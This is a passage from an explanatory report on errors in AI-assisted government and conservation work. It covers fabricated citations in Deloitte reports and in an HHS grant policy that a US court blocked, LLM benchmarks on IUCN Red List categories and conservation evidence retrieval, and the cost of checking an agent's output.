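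Rudge rejected the defence altogether, telling Tadros and Karp that the recommendations could not be trusted because "the core analysis was done by an AI". He based this on the revised report, which disclosed the tool used to analyse code. In its letter to the Department of Finance, however, Deloitte blamed the errors on the tools it used for citations and for the case summary. The false references are therefore not evidence that the code analysis was wrong, though they are a reason to ask how carefully Deloitte checked it. Deloitte contributed to the confusion by mentioning in its summary of the revisions that it had added the code tool to the methodology, but not mentioning the tools that caused the errors.

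In Canada, Deloitte told Fortune that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations" and that the citation corrections "do not impact the report findings". This is the least convincing version of the defence, because The Independent found that the report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Suppose a report recommends virtual appointments because a study found that they save $200 per patient. If the study does not exist, nobody knows where the $200 came from, and a real study might show a saving of $50 or none. Deloitte would need to show that real sources support the same conclusions, and it did not do so in its statement to Fortune. The recommendations could still be right, but this evidence gives the public no good reason to accept them.

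The White House did not defend the findings of the children's health report in detail. The "formatting issues" it blamed could explain a dead link or a misplaced author, but not citations to studies that don't exist. HealthDay and iAfrica do not link the nonexistent studies to particular conclusions, so readers cannot tell from their coverage whether the findings hold up. iAfrica does not link ENISA's 26 footnotes to particular conclusions either, and it reports an admission but no defence of the findings.

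Malatsi could have made the same defence, because none of the accounts links a fabricated reference to a particular proposal. The case for an AI Safety Institute, for example, may not have depended on any of the fabricated references. He withdrew the policy anyway, which was easier because it was still a draft, whereas DEWR had already begun to act on the urgent problems that Deloitte identified.

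## Errors in binding decisions and the response of courts and regulators

Deloitte could tell the public that its findings still stood without having to prove it, but a US agency whose decision binds people may have to defend its reasons in court. In August 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) grant policy that he considered likely to be unlawful. HHS had cited studies that appeared not to exist, among many other faults, according to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in *Hennepin County v. HHS*.

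### How a US court reviews an agency's reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge a federal agency's decision in court if it harms them. Under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, the judge considers whether the decision was reasonable and whether the agency reasonably explained it, not whether the policy is the best one available.

In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court listed four ways to fail this test, and judges still use the list. The examples below treat the ministry with the grass strips as a US agency that Congress has told to reduce nitrate in streams.

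| The agency fails if it ... | Example |
| --- | --- |
| relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | It chooses 15-metre strips because they look attractive |
| entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | It never asks whether strips work in winter, when most of the nitrate reaches the streams |
| gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it | It says that strips work on clay, but every trial in its files found no effect there |
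| reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of view or a product of expertise | It claims that one strip will clean an entire river system |

The judge normally works from the administrative record and considers only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. Suppose farmers challenge the rule on clay soils, which rests only on the invented 2019 article, and the agency's staff then find a real trial that supports the rule. The court can't use that trial to uphold the rule, because the agency didn't rely on it. The agency would usually have to make the decision again with the trial in the record.

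A fabricated citation is not on the Supreme Court's list, and it does not always invalidate a decision. The Act also requires judges to consider whether an error was prejudicial, which broadly means whether it mattered.

### The teen pregnancy grants

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. HHS can spend up to a tenth of this on training, evaluation and other support. Of the rest, the law reserves 75% for "Tier 1" grants to copy programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation" and 25% for "Tier 2" grants to develop and test new approaches. A Tier 2 program that proves effective can qualify for Tier 1.

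On 23 June 2026 HHS published notices inviting applications for both tiers. Grantees had to teach "sexual risk avoidance", meaning abstinence, and "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions.

Three days later, HHS cancelled 53 of the program's 67 existing grants two years early (South Seattle Emerald, *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, 2026). HHS planned to spend the money on projects that met the new terms.

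Three grantees sued on 14 July: Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State, and Planned Parenthood of the Heartland. SIECUS, a sex education group that did not hold a grant, joined them. Cooper ruled on 19 August, 57 days after HHS published the notices.

### Seven articles on body literacy

HHS cited seven articles to support the body literacy requirement. Cooper wrote that the notices cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support HHS's statements. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

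Cooper took the count of missing articles from a declaration by Kate Talmor, which he quoted. She could not find five of the seven articles as HHS had cited them. Two appeared to be "completely made up". The other three were not in the journals HHS named, but different journals had published articles with similar titles. HHS could have meant to cite those articles and misattributed them, or a language model could have invented the three references by blending real titles, as GPT-4.1 did in Niimi's test.

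Talmor made the count, although HealthDay credits it to the judge. She is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, as the signature on Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) shows, so she had a reason to look for faults. Her count is still fairly credible, because HHS could have refuted it by producing the missing articles and Cooper described the plaintiffs' evidence as uncontroverted. HHS also didn't answer a request for comment from the Washington Post, according to HealthDay.

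The count covers only articles that Talmor could not find as cited. Cooper also referred to articles that did not support HHS's statements, but he gave no number for those. The two articles that Talmor did find may therefore have been cited for claims they don't support.

Cooper did not find that HHS had used AI. The only sign of it in his written opinion is the type of error, which is weaker evidence than an admission or a marker such as "oaicite". AI use is still plausible, particularly since that marker had appeared a year earlier in the "Make America Healthy Again" report, produced under the same health secretary. But the legal test would be the same if an HHS employee had made up the two articles without AI, since they would be equally useless as evidence.

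Crosscheck's claim that a judge found HHS had based its policy on nonexistent citations overstates the ruling. Cooper wrote only that some of the studies appeared not to exist. The ruling was preliminary, and HHS had cited those studies for one part of the policy.

### The evidence that the law required

Correcting the citations would probably not have saved the body literacy requirement. For Tier 1, the law requires programs that have already been rigorously evaluated. Seven real articles on how well teenagers understand their bodies would not meet that standard unless at least one evaluated a program.

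HHS wrote in the Tier 1 notice of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". A witness for the plaintiffs said that no existing curriculum both centred on body literacy and met the notice's other conditions. Cooper cited a 2020 appeals court ruling on the same program, which held that nobody can replicate a program that has never been implemented. He thought the requirement probably conflicted with the law for Tier 1, but he did not decide that question because the plaintiffs had an even stronger case that the policy was arbitrary.

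Tier 2 is for untested ideas, so HHS didn't need proof that body literacy worked. But it did need to explain why every Tier 2 grantee had to focus on body literacy when the department had funded many other new approaches before, and Cooper found that it had given no explanation.

The Tier 1 notice also no longer mentioned HHS's own evidence review, a process similar to peer review that HHS had used in earlier rounds to identify programs eligible for replication. The review would have required evidence for the programs that HHS funded, though it wouldn't have checked the footnotes in a grant notice.

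### The other grounds for the ruling

The false citations take up one sentence and a supporting reference in a 61-page opinion. Cooper gave so many other reasons that he would almost certainly have ruled the same way without the false citations. The case is weak evidence that a false citation alone can overturn a decision.

Another reason was vagueness. HHS wouldn't fund programs that "normalize" sexual activity among minors, but it never defined the word. When it cancelled Hennepin County's grant on this basis, the county could only guess what it had done wrong, and wondered whether HHS objected to any program that talked about sex. HHS also didn't define "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) or "gender ideology".

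The HHS notices also failed to address contrary evidence. The plaintiffs' witnesses said that teaching only abstinence neither delays sex nor reduces pregnancy. Congress had also set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education, which suggests that it wanted the main program to cover more than that. Cooper compared this to Congress giving $100 million to college sports and another $35 million to college bobsledding, where an agency that spent the whole $100 million on bobsledding would be ignoring the difference between the two funds.

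An agency can also cite a real source without showing that it applies. HHS required grantees to let parents withdraw their children from parts of a program, citing *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about schools. Many of the funded programs don't take place in schools, and HHS did not explain why the decision should apply to them. To find this problem, a checker would have had to know what the case was about and where the programs operate, not just that the case exists.

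Finally, HHS hadn't acknowledged in the notices how much it was changing. It had previously said that grantees needed more than two years to build relationships in their communities, but it cut the grant period from five years to two without mentioning that earlier position. It also gave bonus points to applicants that had never held one of the grants. An agency can change its policy, but it has to show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons.

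HHS had received a warning about its reasoning in October 2025, when another judge on the same court, Beryl Howell, set aside an earlier HHS notice that contained several of the same restrictions. Howell ruled in her *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), as Cooper recounts, that the notice was too vague and lacked any reasoned explanation.

### HHS's defence

Most of HHS's defence was about whether the court could hear the case. The table summarises the main arguments in HHS's *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), another argument that Cooper quotes from that document, and his answers.

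| HHS's argument | Cooper's answer |
| --- | --- |
| The cancelled grants are contracts, so disputes about them belong in the Court of Federal Claims | This may be right, so the court will not restore the grants for now |
| The new notices did not harm the plaintiffs, who could have applied but chose not to | The new terms kept them from competing on an equal footing |
| Congress left HHS to decide how to distribute the money, so courts can't review its choices | Congress set standards that a court can apply, such as "proven effective" |
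| The notices are not final decisions, because HHS has not chosen the recipients | The criteria are final and already rule the plaintiffs' programs out |
| An agency can change its priorities without showing that the new ones are better | True, but it still has to give good reasons |

Two of these arguments would have made it much harder to challenge the false citations. If Congress had given HHS complete discretion, no court could have reviewed whether the department's reasons were sound. If the notices had not counted as final, the plaintiffs would have had to wait to sue until HHS chose the recipients, and it might have paid out the money by then.

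HHS said much less about the policy itself, telling the court that a full discussion was not possible in an emergency proceeding. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) argued that HHS had hardly defended the policy on its merits. HHS had a point about time, because it filed its response nine days after the plaintiffs' motion, but that was long enough to look for seven articles.

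At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften the policy by saying that not all of the teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible, but HHS had written in the notices that grantees were "required" or "expected" to promote both. He refused to consider the lawyer's version because it was not the agency's reasoning at the time. The same rule would prevent HHS from replacing the missing articles with better ones during the lawsuit and asking the court to uphold the original decision on that basis.

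### What the injunction changed

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order issued while a case continues. To get one, the plaintiffs had to show that they were likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair, and that an order was fair to both sides and in the public interest. Cooper wrote his opinion quickly and without the full administrative record, and warned that his conclusions were tentative. HHS could still win the case, for example if the record contains evidence and reasoning that he has not seen.

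Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars HHS from carrying out the new policy until the court decides the case. HHS therefore can't award grants under the June notices, although it can issue new notices under the old guidelines.

The order did not restore the 53 cancelled grants, which were worth nearly $70 million. HealthDay's headline, *Community Health Grants Spared for Now*, could suggest that it did. Education Week (2026) more accurately reports that Cooper partly sided with the grantees.

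Cooper did not order the payments because the law on such grants is unsettled. If they count as contracts, only the Court of Federal Claims may be able to order HHS to pay them, and an appeals court is expected to rule on a similar question soon. SIECUS could avoid this problem because it had no contract with the government, but it had not shown irreparable harm. The three grantees had shown such harm, but Cooper was not sure enough that he had the power to order payment. He also saw a risk that HHS could not recover the money if he was wrong.

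The grantees may therefore suffer lasting damage even if they win. King County told the court that its money would run out within two months and that three years of research would largely be wasted. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already begun laying off staff. The false citations did not directly cause these losses. In the cancellation letters, HHS cited its new priorities and objected to the programs' content. But the delay would be just as harmful if a false citation were the main reason for a decision.

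The case continues. According to Georgetown Law's list of major filings, the plaintiffs asked the court on 2 September to hold funds. They probably wanted to keep the money available until the case ends, since the government's financial year closed on 30 September. HHS responded on 11 September, and the plaintiffs replied on 16 September. As of 22 September, the list showed no decision on the request and no appeal against the injunction.

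### Decisions based on a chatbot's classifications

AI can also contribute to an unlawful decision without inventing a source. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (May 2026) concerned more than 1,400 grants that the government cancelled after adopting ChatGPT's classifications of them. The fault lay in the question that officials asked and the judgement they made.

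The undefined terms in the HHS notices help explain how this kind of error can happen. Suppose an official gives a chatbot descriptions of 1,000 health projects and asks whether each one "normalises" sexual activity. The chatbot will probably answer yes or no for every project, even though nobody has defined the word for it. It may count a lesson on condoms in one project and ignore a similar lesson in another, leaving the official with a neat list that follows no consistent rule.

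As with other reasoning errors, checking the list against the project descriptions would not solve the problem. Someone has to decide what the category means, whether the law allows the agency to use it, and whether each project belongs in it. An official who adopts the chatbot's answers without doing this has let the chatbot make the decision. If a grantee sues, the agency may have little besides those answers to explain the decision to the court.

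### Drafting regulations with AI

An agency can also use a language model to draft regulations, which have much wider effects than grant notices. Writing a regulation can take years, and a model can produce a first draft in minutes. If a safety rule is out of date, replacing it sooner could prevent injuries. Officials could also spend less time on routine passages, such as definitions and summaries of existing law, and more on the difficult choices.

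Under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, an agency has to explain its choice no matter who or what wrote the draft. But a model can write a fluent explanation for a choice that nobody at the agency has thought through, and the officials who sign the regulation may not notice.

Public comment gives outsiders a chance to find a false reference before a regulation takes effect, as they did in South Africa. An agency usually has to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. If a comment identifies a false reference, the agency can correct the evidence and reconsider the proposal. If it ignores the comment and adopts the regulation anyway, its opponents have a strong argument in court.

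An agency can easily lose the time it saves on drafting to a lawsuit. HHS's notices were in effect for only eight weeks before Cooper blocked them, and the department then had to choose between defending them and starting again under the old guidelines. Looking up the seven articles before publication would probably have taken less than an hour. The check would have warned HHS that it had very little evidence for body literacy, though it would not have saved the policy.

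## Errors in conservation assessments and environmental review

A US agency that cites missing studies may have to answer for them in court, as HHS did. In conservation, an error can spread widely without a lawsuit because governments, funders and companies all reuse IUCN's Red List categories for species. Language models are bad at recalling these categories from memory, but much better at answering conservation questions when software first finds the right document for them. Neither result shows whether an agent can work out a category itself by applying numerical rules to data about a species.

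### How a species gets its category

IUCN's scale runs from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered and Extinct in the Wild to Extinct. IUCN calls Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered species "threatened". Two other labels cover species with too little data (Data Deficient) and species that nobody has evaluated. *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, by Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, reports that IUCN had assessed 172,620 species by 2025 and classed 48,646 of them as threatened.

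IUCN (2012) sets five criteria for the threatened categories. The table gives the main thresholds for Endangered.

| Criterion | What it measures | Threshold for Endangered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Fall in population | Usually at least 50% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer |
| B | Small range | Extent of occurrence under 5,000 km² or area of occupancy under 500 km², plus further conditions |
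| C | Small, declining population | Fewer than 2,500 mature individuals, plus further conditions |
| D | Very small population | Fewer than 250 mature individuals |
| E | Calculated chance of extinction | At least 20% within 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer |

A species has to meet only one criterion. The assessor checks it against all of them, as far as the data allow, and uses the highest category that results. Akçakaya and colleagues compare this to an emergency doctor who treats a patient's worst symptom rather than averaging them all. Thousands of scientists, mostly unpaid, do the work. According to IUCN's *Rules of Procedure*, institutions are in charge for some groups of species, as BirdLife International is for birds.

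Governments use Red List data when they propose changes to the lists of species covered by CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in wild animals and plants. More than 100 countries have published national Red Lists, often using IUCN's criteria, and governments have used them to decide which species to protect by law. Funders such as the Global Environment Facility rely on Red List data to allocate money.

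IUCN didn't intend the Red List to be the only basis for such choices, because a category measures extinction risk, not a conservation project's cost or chance of success. A wrong category therefore doesn't automatically change a trade rule or cancel a grant, but it misleads the people who make those decisions.

### A worked example

Criterion B uses two measures of range. The extent of occurrence is the area of the smallest shape without inward corners that encloses all the places where a species lives. The area of occupancy is the part of that area where the species is present, according to SANBI's *Glossary of Red List terms*. Assessors measure it by laying a grid of 2 km by 2 km squares over the map and adding up the area of the occupied squares.

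Suppose a frog has an extent of occurrence of 12,000 km² and an area of occupancy of 400 km², or 100 occupied squares. It lives at four locations and its habitat is shrinking. (A location, in IUCN's sense, is an area where a single threat, such as a new disease, could affect all the frogs.)

| Category | Extent of occurrence | Area of occupancy | Number of locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | Under 20,000 km² | Under 2,000 km² | 10 or fewer |
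| Endangered | Under 5,000 km² | Under 500 km² | 5 or fewer |
| Critically Endangered | Under 100 km² | Under 10 km² | 1 |

To qualify for a category, the frog must have a range below one of the two area thresholds and meet two of three further conditions: few locations or a severely fragmented population, a continuing decline, and extreme fluctuations. The frog's four locations and shrinking habitat satisfy two of these at the Endangered level.

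An agent might assess a frog with an extent of occurrence of 12,000 km² and an area of occupancy of 400 km². If it checks only the extent of occurrence, it classes the frog as Vulnerable, because 12,000 km² is below the 20,000 km² threshold for that category but above the 5,000 km² threshold for Endangered. The correct category is Endangered, because the area of occupancy is below the 500 km² threshold for Endangered and the higher category applies. The error is in the agent's reasoning, since the figures are correct.

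The correct IUCN code is "EN B2ab(iii)", in which B2 stands for the area of occupancy. The agent would write "VU B1ab(iii)", and a reviewer who knows the system could ask why B2 is missing.

An agent that looks only at the smaller area can make the opposite mistake and choose too high a threat category. If the frog lived at eight locations and its population was not severely fragmented, it would meet only one of the further conditions for Endangered (the decline), so the correct category would be Vulnerable.

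The size of the grid also affects the result. Suppose the agent finds a map of the frog's range drawn with 10 km by 10 km squares, and the 100 small occupied squares fall within 30 of the large ones. The agent then calculates an area of occupancy of 3,000 km², which is too large for the frog to qualify even as Vulnerable under that measure. IUCN's thresholds are meant for the finer grid, so the result is wrong even though the map and the multiplication are correct.

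People don't apply the criteria perfectly either. Akçakaya and colleagues describe a test in which assessors classified pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using data from before the extinction. They correctly put the extinct species in high-risk categories and the survivors in low-risk ones, but their results varied a lot because they interpreted the same evidence differently. A fair test of an agent would compare it with trained assessors working from the same data.

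### Recalling a category from memory

Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, notes that assessing a major group of species often takes two to five years, which gives conservation bodies a good reason to try language models. In August 2025, he tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on questions about 21,955 species that IUCN had assessed in 2022 and 2023. The models could not search the web, and Uryu left out models that specialise in reasoning, so the test measures chatbots' recall rather than the abilities of agents.

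| Task | What the model had to do | Scoring | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxonomy | Choose the species' classification, from kingdom to family, from a set of options | Half credit for some incomplete answers | 94.9% |
| Threats | Choose from 12 broad types of threat | Partial credit | 46.4% |
| Distribution | Choose from a list of about 195 countries | Partial credit | 45.6% |
| Red List category | Give the category code | Exact match only | 27.2% |

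The prompt for the last task described the model as an expert on the Red List, listed the nine category codes and named a species. The model had to reply with only a code, or with "null" if the species was not on the list or the model could not determine its status. Two of the prompt's three examples were real species, the brown bear and a salamander, both Least Concern. The third was "Unknown species", with the answer "null".

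A program that always gave the most common category would have scored 32.2%. The models averaged 27.2%, which is below this baseline, although Uryu writes that they beat it. GPT-4.1 scored 42.8%, but the other four models averaged about 23%.

Uryu argues that these results show a "knowledge-reasoning gap", in which models retrieve facts well but cannot apply the numerical thresholds that separate the categories, and he attributes this gap to their architecture. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because the prompt contained no data to compare with a threshold. A model given only the frog's name has to remember what IUCN published and can't compare 400 km² with the 500 km² threshold.

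Models may memorize a species' family more reliably than its Red List category, which could explain much of the gap. A species usually stays in the same family, and many texts about it mention the family. Its Red List category can change at each reassessment. If IUCN moved the frog from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2022, most of the text about it in a model's training data may still give the old category. A model that repeated the old category would be wrong by one step, an error that Uryu interprets as trouble with thresholds. Uryu also made half of the taxonomy questions easier by choosing the wrong options at random. The models scored 98.0% on those, compared with 91.8% when the wrong options were closely related groups.

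Some of the failures may not have been wrong categories. Of 109,755 answers, about 79,900 did not match IUCN's category. Uryu highlights 2,862 cases in which a model called an Endangered species Vulnerable and writes that these were 21.2% of all misclassifications, but they were less than 4% of the 79,900 failures.

The two figures would agree if Uryu's count of misclassifications left out "null" answers. In that case, the models gave about 13,500 wrong categories and nearly 30,000 correct ones, and returned null most of the time. This is a guess, because the results don't include a count of null answers. The difference matters because an assessor can look up a species when a model returns null, but may not notice a wrong category.

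The scores for different groups of species also suggest that the test measured memory. The models gave the right category for 35% of vertebrates but only 19.3% of plants. Among vertebrates, they were right for 50.8% of mammals, 36.4% of birds and 33.5% of amphibians. People write far more about mammals than about most plants, so this pattern resembles Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalled highly cited papers better than obscure ones. The bias was much weaker in taxonomy, where vertebrate scores ranged from 93.9% for birds to 97.1% for amphibians.

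This bias could mislead an official who tests a model on familiar animals. About 45% of the species on the Red List are plants, and a model that correctly reports the status of tigers and pandas may be unable to do so for a rare orchid.

Uryu's results on threats are hard to interpret. The paper reports that 90.3% of answers named at least one correct threat and that models gave an average of 1.7 false threats per species. An answer with one correct threat and 1.7 false ones would have a precision (the share of named threats that are correct) of about 37%, but the paper reports a precision of only 4.2%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or based on an unusual definition.

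Models released since August 2025 may have memorized more. An agent with search could look up the published category, which would solve Uryu's task without reasoning. A species that IUCN has never assessed has no category to look up. A better test of reasoning would be to give a model the frog's range, locations and habitat trend, along with IUCN's criteria, and ask it for the category and the code.

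Uryu's practical advice doesn't depend on his explanation of the gap. He recommends using models to sort literature and extract possible threats and ranges, while human experts apply the thresholds and assign the category. This is sensible if someone checks the extracted data, because an expert who applies the rules correctly to a false range will still assign the wrong category.

### Answering from a database

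Models do much better when they can read the evidence. In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* (2025), Iyer, Christie and colleagues tested ten models on Conservation Evidence, a database of studies on whether conservation actions work. Its staff at the University of Cambridge summarise the studies on each action, such as putting up nest boxes, in a single document. The test used the 2,250 actions with at least one study.

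Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from these documents, and 1,867 remained after automatic filtering. To compare the models with people, two members of the database team picked out 45 questions that were clear and had one correct answer. Six other members answered these questions using the database.

The researchers varied what the models received along with each question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate model, on the 1,867 questions.

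| Documents the model received | Right document included | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Never | 69.8% |
| Two from a keyword search | 61.8% | 83.2% |
| Two from a search by meaning | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| Two from a combined search | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| The right one and a random one on a related topic | Always | 94.4% |
| The right one only | Always | 95.3% |

A keyword search finds documents that share words with the question. If the environment ministry asks about "grass strips beside streams", the search may miss a document that calls them "riparian buffers". A search by meaning converts each text into a list of numbers, designed so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists. It can find the document on riparian buffers, but it may also confuse two documents about similar actions.

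The combined search took the top five documents from each method. A small language model then compared them with the question and chose the best two. Switching from keyword search to the combined search raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points. An organisation that tests a model with one search method therefore can't assume it will be as accurate with another.

GPT-4o sometimes gave the right answer without the right document. It answered 90.2% of questions correctly with the combined search, but that search found the right document only 83.2% of the time. For at least 7% of questions, it must have used memory, a guess or a related document. Iyer and colleagues think the likely reason is that the documents overlap. In a report with citations, some of these correct answers could be attached to a document that doesn't support them.

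On the 45 selected questions, the experts averaged 94.8%. With the combined search, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each scored 97.8%, or 44 out of 45. These differences were not statistically significant, and a single question was worth more than 2 percentage points. Only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did significantly worse than the experts. The combined search found the right document for 88.9% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for the experts. The experts took a median of about two minutes and 20 seconds per question.

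AI appeals to conservation bodies because reviewing evidence by hand can be slow. *New opportunities and challenges for conservation evidence synthesis* (Chang, Cook-Patton and colleagues, 2025) describes a global review of forest regrowth that took three years and hundreds of hours of manual work. The review's database was already three years out of date when the review was published.

But the Cambridge test covers only the easiest part of such a review. Experts had already found the studies and summarised the results, and each question had a correct answer among the options. In a real evidence synthesis, an agent has to decide which studies count, notice contrary results and write the conclusion in its own words. Iyer and colleagues chose simple questions as a first step. They warn that general-purpose models without this kind of design are likely to perform poorly and misinform decision-makers.

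The study's results are compatible with Uryu's. Uryu asked models to recall a label without documents, while Iyer and colleagues supplied documents that usually contained the answer. The scores can't be compared directly, because a random guess would be right 25% of the time with four options and much less often with nine codes. But GPT-4o's improvement from 69.8% to 90.2% within one study is good evidence that access to the right text helps.

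### False wildlife records

A conservation assessment depends on accurate records of where a species lives, however good the assessor is. Some of these records come from iNaturalist, a website where members of the public post photographs of wildlife and machine learning helps to identify the species. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) describes similar software for images from automatic cameras and for recordings of birds, frogs and insects.

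The software can confuse species that look alike. It also needs a lot of training data, which favours common and often-photographed species, so it may fail to recognise rare ones. Experts can correct its mistakes, but Seymour and colleagues point out that ecologists are doing less fieldwork than they used to, so some may lack the experience to do this well.

AI image software can also cause false records. If someone uses it to sharpen a blurred photograph of a bird, it might add markings that the bird didn't have. An expert who identifies the bird from those markings would create a false record despite reading the picture correctly. Such software is not an AI agent, but an agent that gathers records for an assessment could pick up its errors.

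The effect of one false record depends heavily on which measure of range the assessor uses. Suppose a lizard's range spans a rectangle of 80 km by 60 km. Its extent of occurrence is 4,800 km², just under the threshold for Endangered. Its area of occupancy is 600 km², too large for Endangered but small enough for Vulnerable. The lizard meets the other conditions for both categories.

Someone then posts a photograph of a misidentified lizard, taken 100 km beyond the middle of one of the 80 km sides. The shape that encloses all the records now extends to that point, which adds a triangle of 4,000 km² (half of 80 times 100). That one photograph raises the extent of occurrence to 8,800 km² and moves the lizard from Endangered to Vulnerable. The area of occupancy barely changes, because the false record adds only one 4 km² grid square.

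An assessor should be suspicious of a lone record far from the others, but an agent that downloads all the records and calculates the area may not question it unless someone has told it to look for outliers. Deleting every outlier is not a solution, since a distant record may represent a real, previously unknown population.

False records matter even more for species that may have died out. The IUCN presumes a species extinct only when exhaustive surveys have failed to find any individual. One convincing false photograph could delay that conclusion and send a search team to the wrong place.

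### Environmental impact assessments

Authorities often require an environmental impact assessment, a report on how a project is likely to affect wildlife, water and people, before they approve a mine, road or power line. The developer usually pays a consultant to write it. This resembles Deloitte's government contracts, but a developer wants permission to build, so it has less reason than a government client to question a reassuring result.

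Seymour and colleagues warn that AI tools now let people with little training run complex analyses and produce reports that look comprehensive. They expect planners' and regulators' use of these tools to grow quickly, and worry about reports that lack local ecological knowledge.

Suppose a consultant asks an agent whether a rare tortoise lives on the site of a proposed gas well. The agent searches the wildlife databases, finds no records within 20 km and writes that the tortoise is absent. The search was accurate, but if nobody has surveyed the area, the lack of records is almost no evidence that the tortoise is absent. An ecologist who knows the region would ask for a survey, and the authority's staff could catch the error by asking when the area was last surveyed. This could realistically happen in the Great Karoo, a dry region of South Africa that Seymour and colleagues describe as relatively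 unknown biologically, and where the government is again making it easier to explore for shale gas.

Members of the public and campaign groups can also introduce false references when they comment on a project. An objector may ask a chatbot for evidence that a wind farm will harm a local bird, and the chatbot may invent a study. The official who has to respond then spends time looking for a study that doesn't exist, as archivists do when they receive requests for imaginary documents. Public comment can also help to expose such errors, as it did with the false references in South Africa's AI policy.

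### Documented harm and warnings

Seymour and colleagues write as though uncritical use of AI in impact assessments were already happening, but they don't name an assessment in which it has. Their error rates, from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Google's Bard, come from Chelli and colleagues' 2024 study of chatbots and medical reviews. Seymour and colleagues describe these as rates of fabricated information in the results, but Chelli and colleagues measured false references. The figures are therefore poor evidence about current agents or environmental reports.

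Their method was also designed to find emerging problems rather than measure existing ones. Fourteen biodiversity professionals proposed 51 issues and scored them anonymously, before and after a long discussion. They gave high scores to issues that were new or about to grow sharply, and low scores to familiar ones. The two AI issues among the final ten show that informed people expect trouble. That expectation is worth taking seriously, but it is not a documented case of harm.

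The experiments did not examine real decisions either. Uryu compared models' answers with categories that IUCN had already published, and Iyer and colleagues set an exam. Neither study traced whether a wrong answer affected an assessment, a trade rule or a grant. The altered ranges and missed tortoises above illustrate how harm could occur.

Harm from AI could also be hard to recognise in IUCN's records. When a species' category changes, the assessor has to give a reason from a standard list, which includes "incorrect data" and misinterpretation of the criteria, according to IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025). An assessor would give the first reason for correcting the lizard's category and the second for correcting the frog's. Neither reason shows whether a person or an agent made the mistake, so counting these corrections would not show how many involved AI.

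IUCN allows a category that was wrong from the start to be corrected without delay, whereas a species that has recovered must normally stay below the threshold for five years before it moves to a lower-risk category. To make the correction, the assessor has to check the species against all the criteria again, which would catch an agent's failure to apply the second measure of range.

IUCN also has a resolution on developing a policy for AI in conservation and on "the integrity of digital evidence" (IUCN, 2025). It recognises that AI can help with monitoring and detecting threats, and raises concerns about environmental and social harm. Requiring each assessment to disclose AI use would make it possible to compare error rates with and without AI.

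## Why checking can take as long as doing the work

Looking up HHS's seven articles or the 67 sources in South Africa's draft policy would not have taken long, but a lookup only shows whether a source exists. To find out whether the sources support the text, and whether the agent missed any important ones, a person has to repeat much of the original research. This can take as long as doing the job by hand, although trials of narrower tasks have found meaningful time savings.

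### The condition for saving time

Delegating a task to an agent saves a person time only if

time to instruct + time to check + (chance of failure × time to fix) < time to do the task by hand

The agent's running time doesn't count, because the person can do something else while it works. The product in brackets is the average repair time per review. If three in ten reviews need repairs, and each of those takes 10 hours to repair, the average is 3 hours.

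Suppose an official at the environment ministry needs a review of 60 sources on grass strips. The table uses assumed hours to illustrate the condition.

| Step | By hand | With an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructing the agent | 0 | 1 |
| Searching for studies (with an agent, for studies it omitted) | 10 | 10 |
| Confirming that the sources exist | 0 | 2 |
| Reading the sources (with an agent, to see whether they support its claims) | 20 | 20 |
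| Writing the review | 6 | 0 |
| Expected repairs | 0 | 3 |
| Total hours | 36 | 36 |

The agent saves the official 6 hours of writing but adds 6 hours of instructions, lookups and repairs. In the other 30 hours, the official does the same work as without the agent. Reading a source takes 20 minutes whether the official reads it to write a sentence or to check one. The lookups to confirm that cited papers exist are extra work, because an official who finds a paper in a database and opens it already knows that it exists.

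A more reliable agent would save little time by itself. Even if it made no mistakes, the total would fall only from 36 hours to 33, because the official would still have to finish the check to know that the review was correct. To save more time, the official needs a good reason to check less.

The condition leaves out errors that remain after the check. People miss some of an agent's errors, but they also make errors when they do the work by hand, so a fair comparison has to include the quality of both results as well as the time.

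### Why omissions cost the most to find

Because an omitted study has no footnote to check, the official has to search the databases again to find it. The new search should preferably use different terms, since repeating the agent's search would probably miss the same studies.

If the 10-hour search finds two missing trials, it has taken 5 hours per trial, compared with 20 minutes to check a source the agent cited. If it finds none, the official still can't be certain that none are missing.

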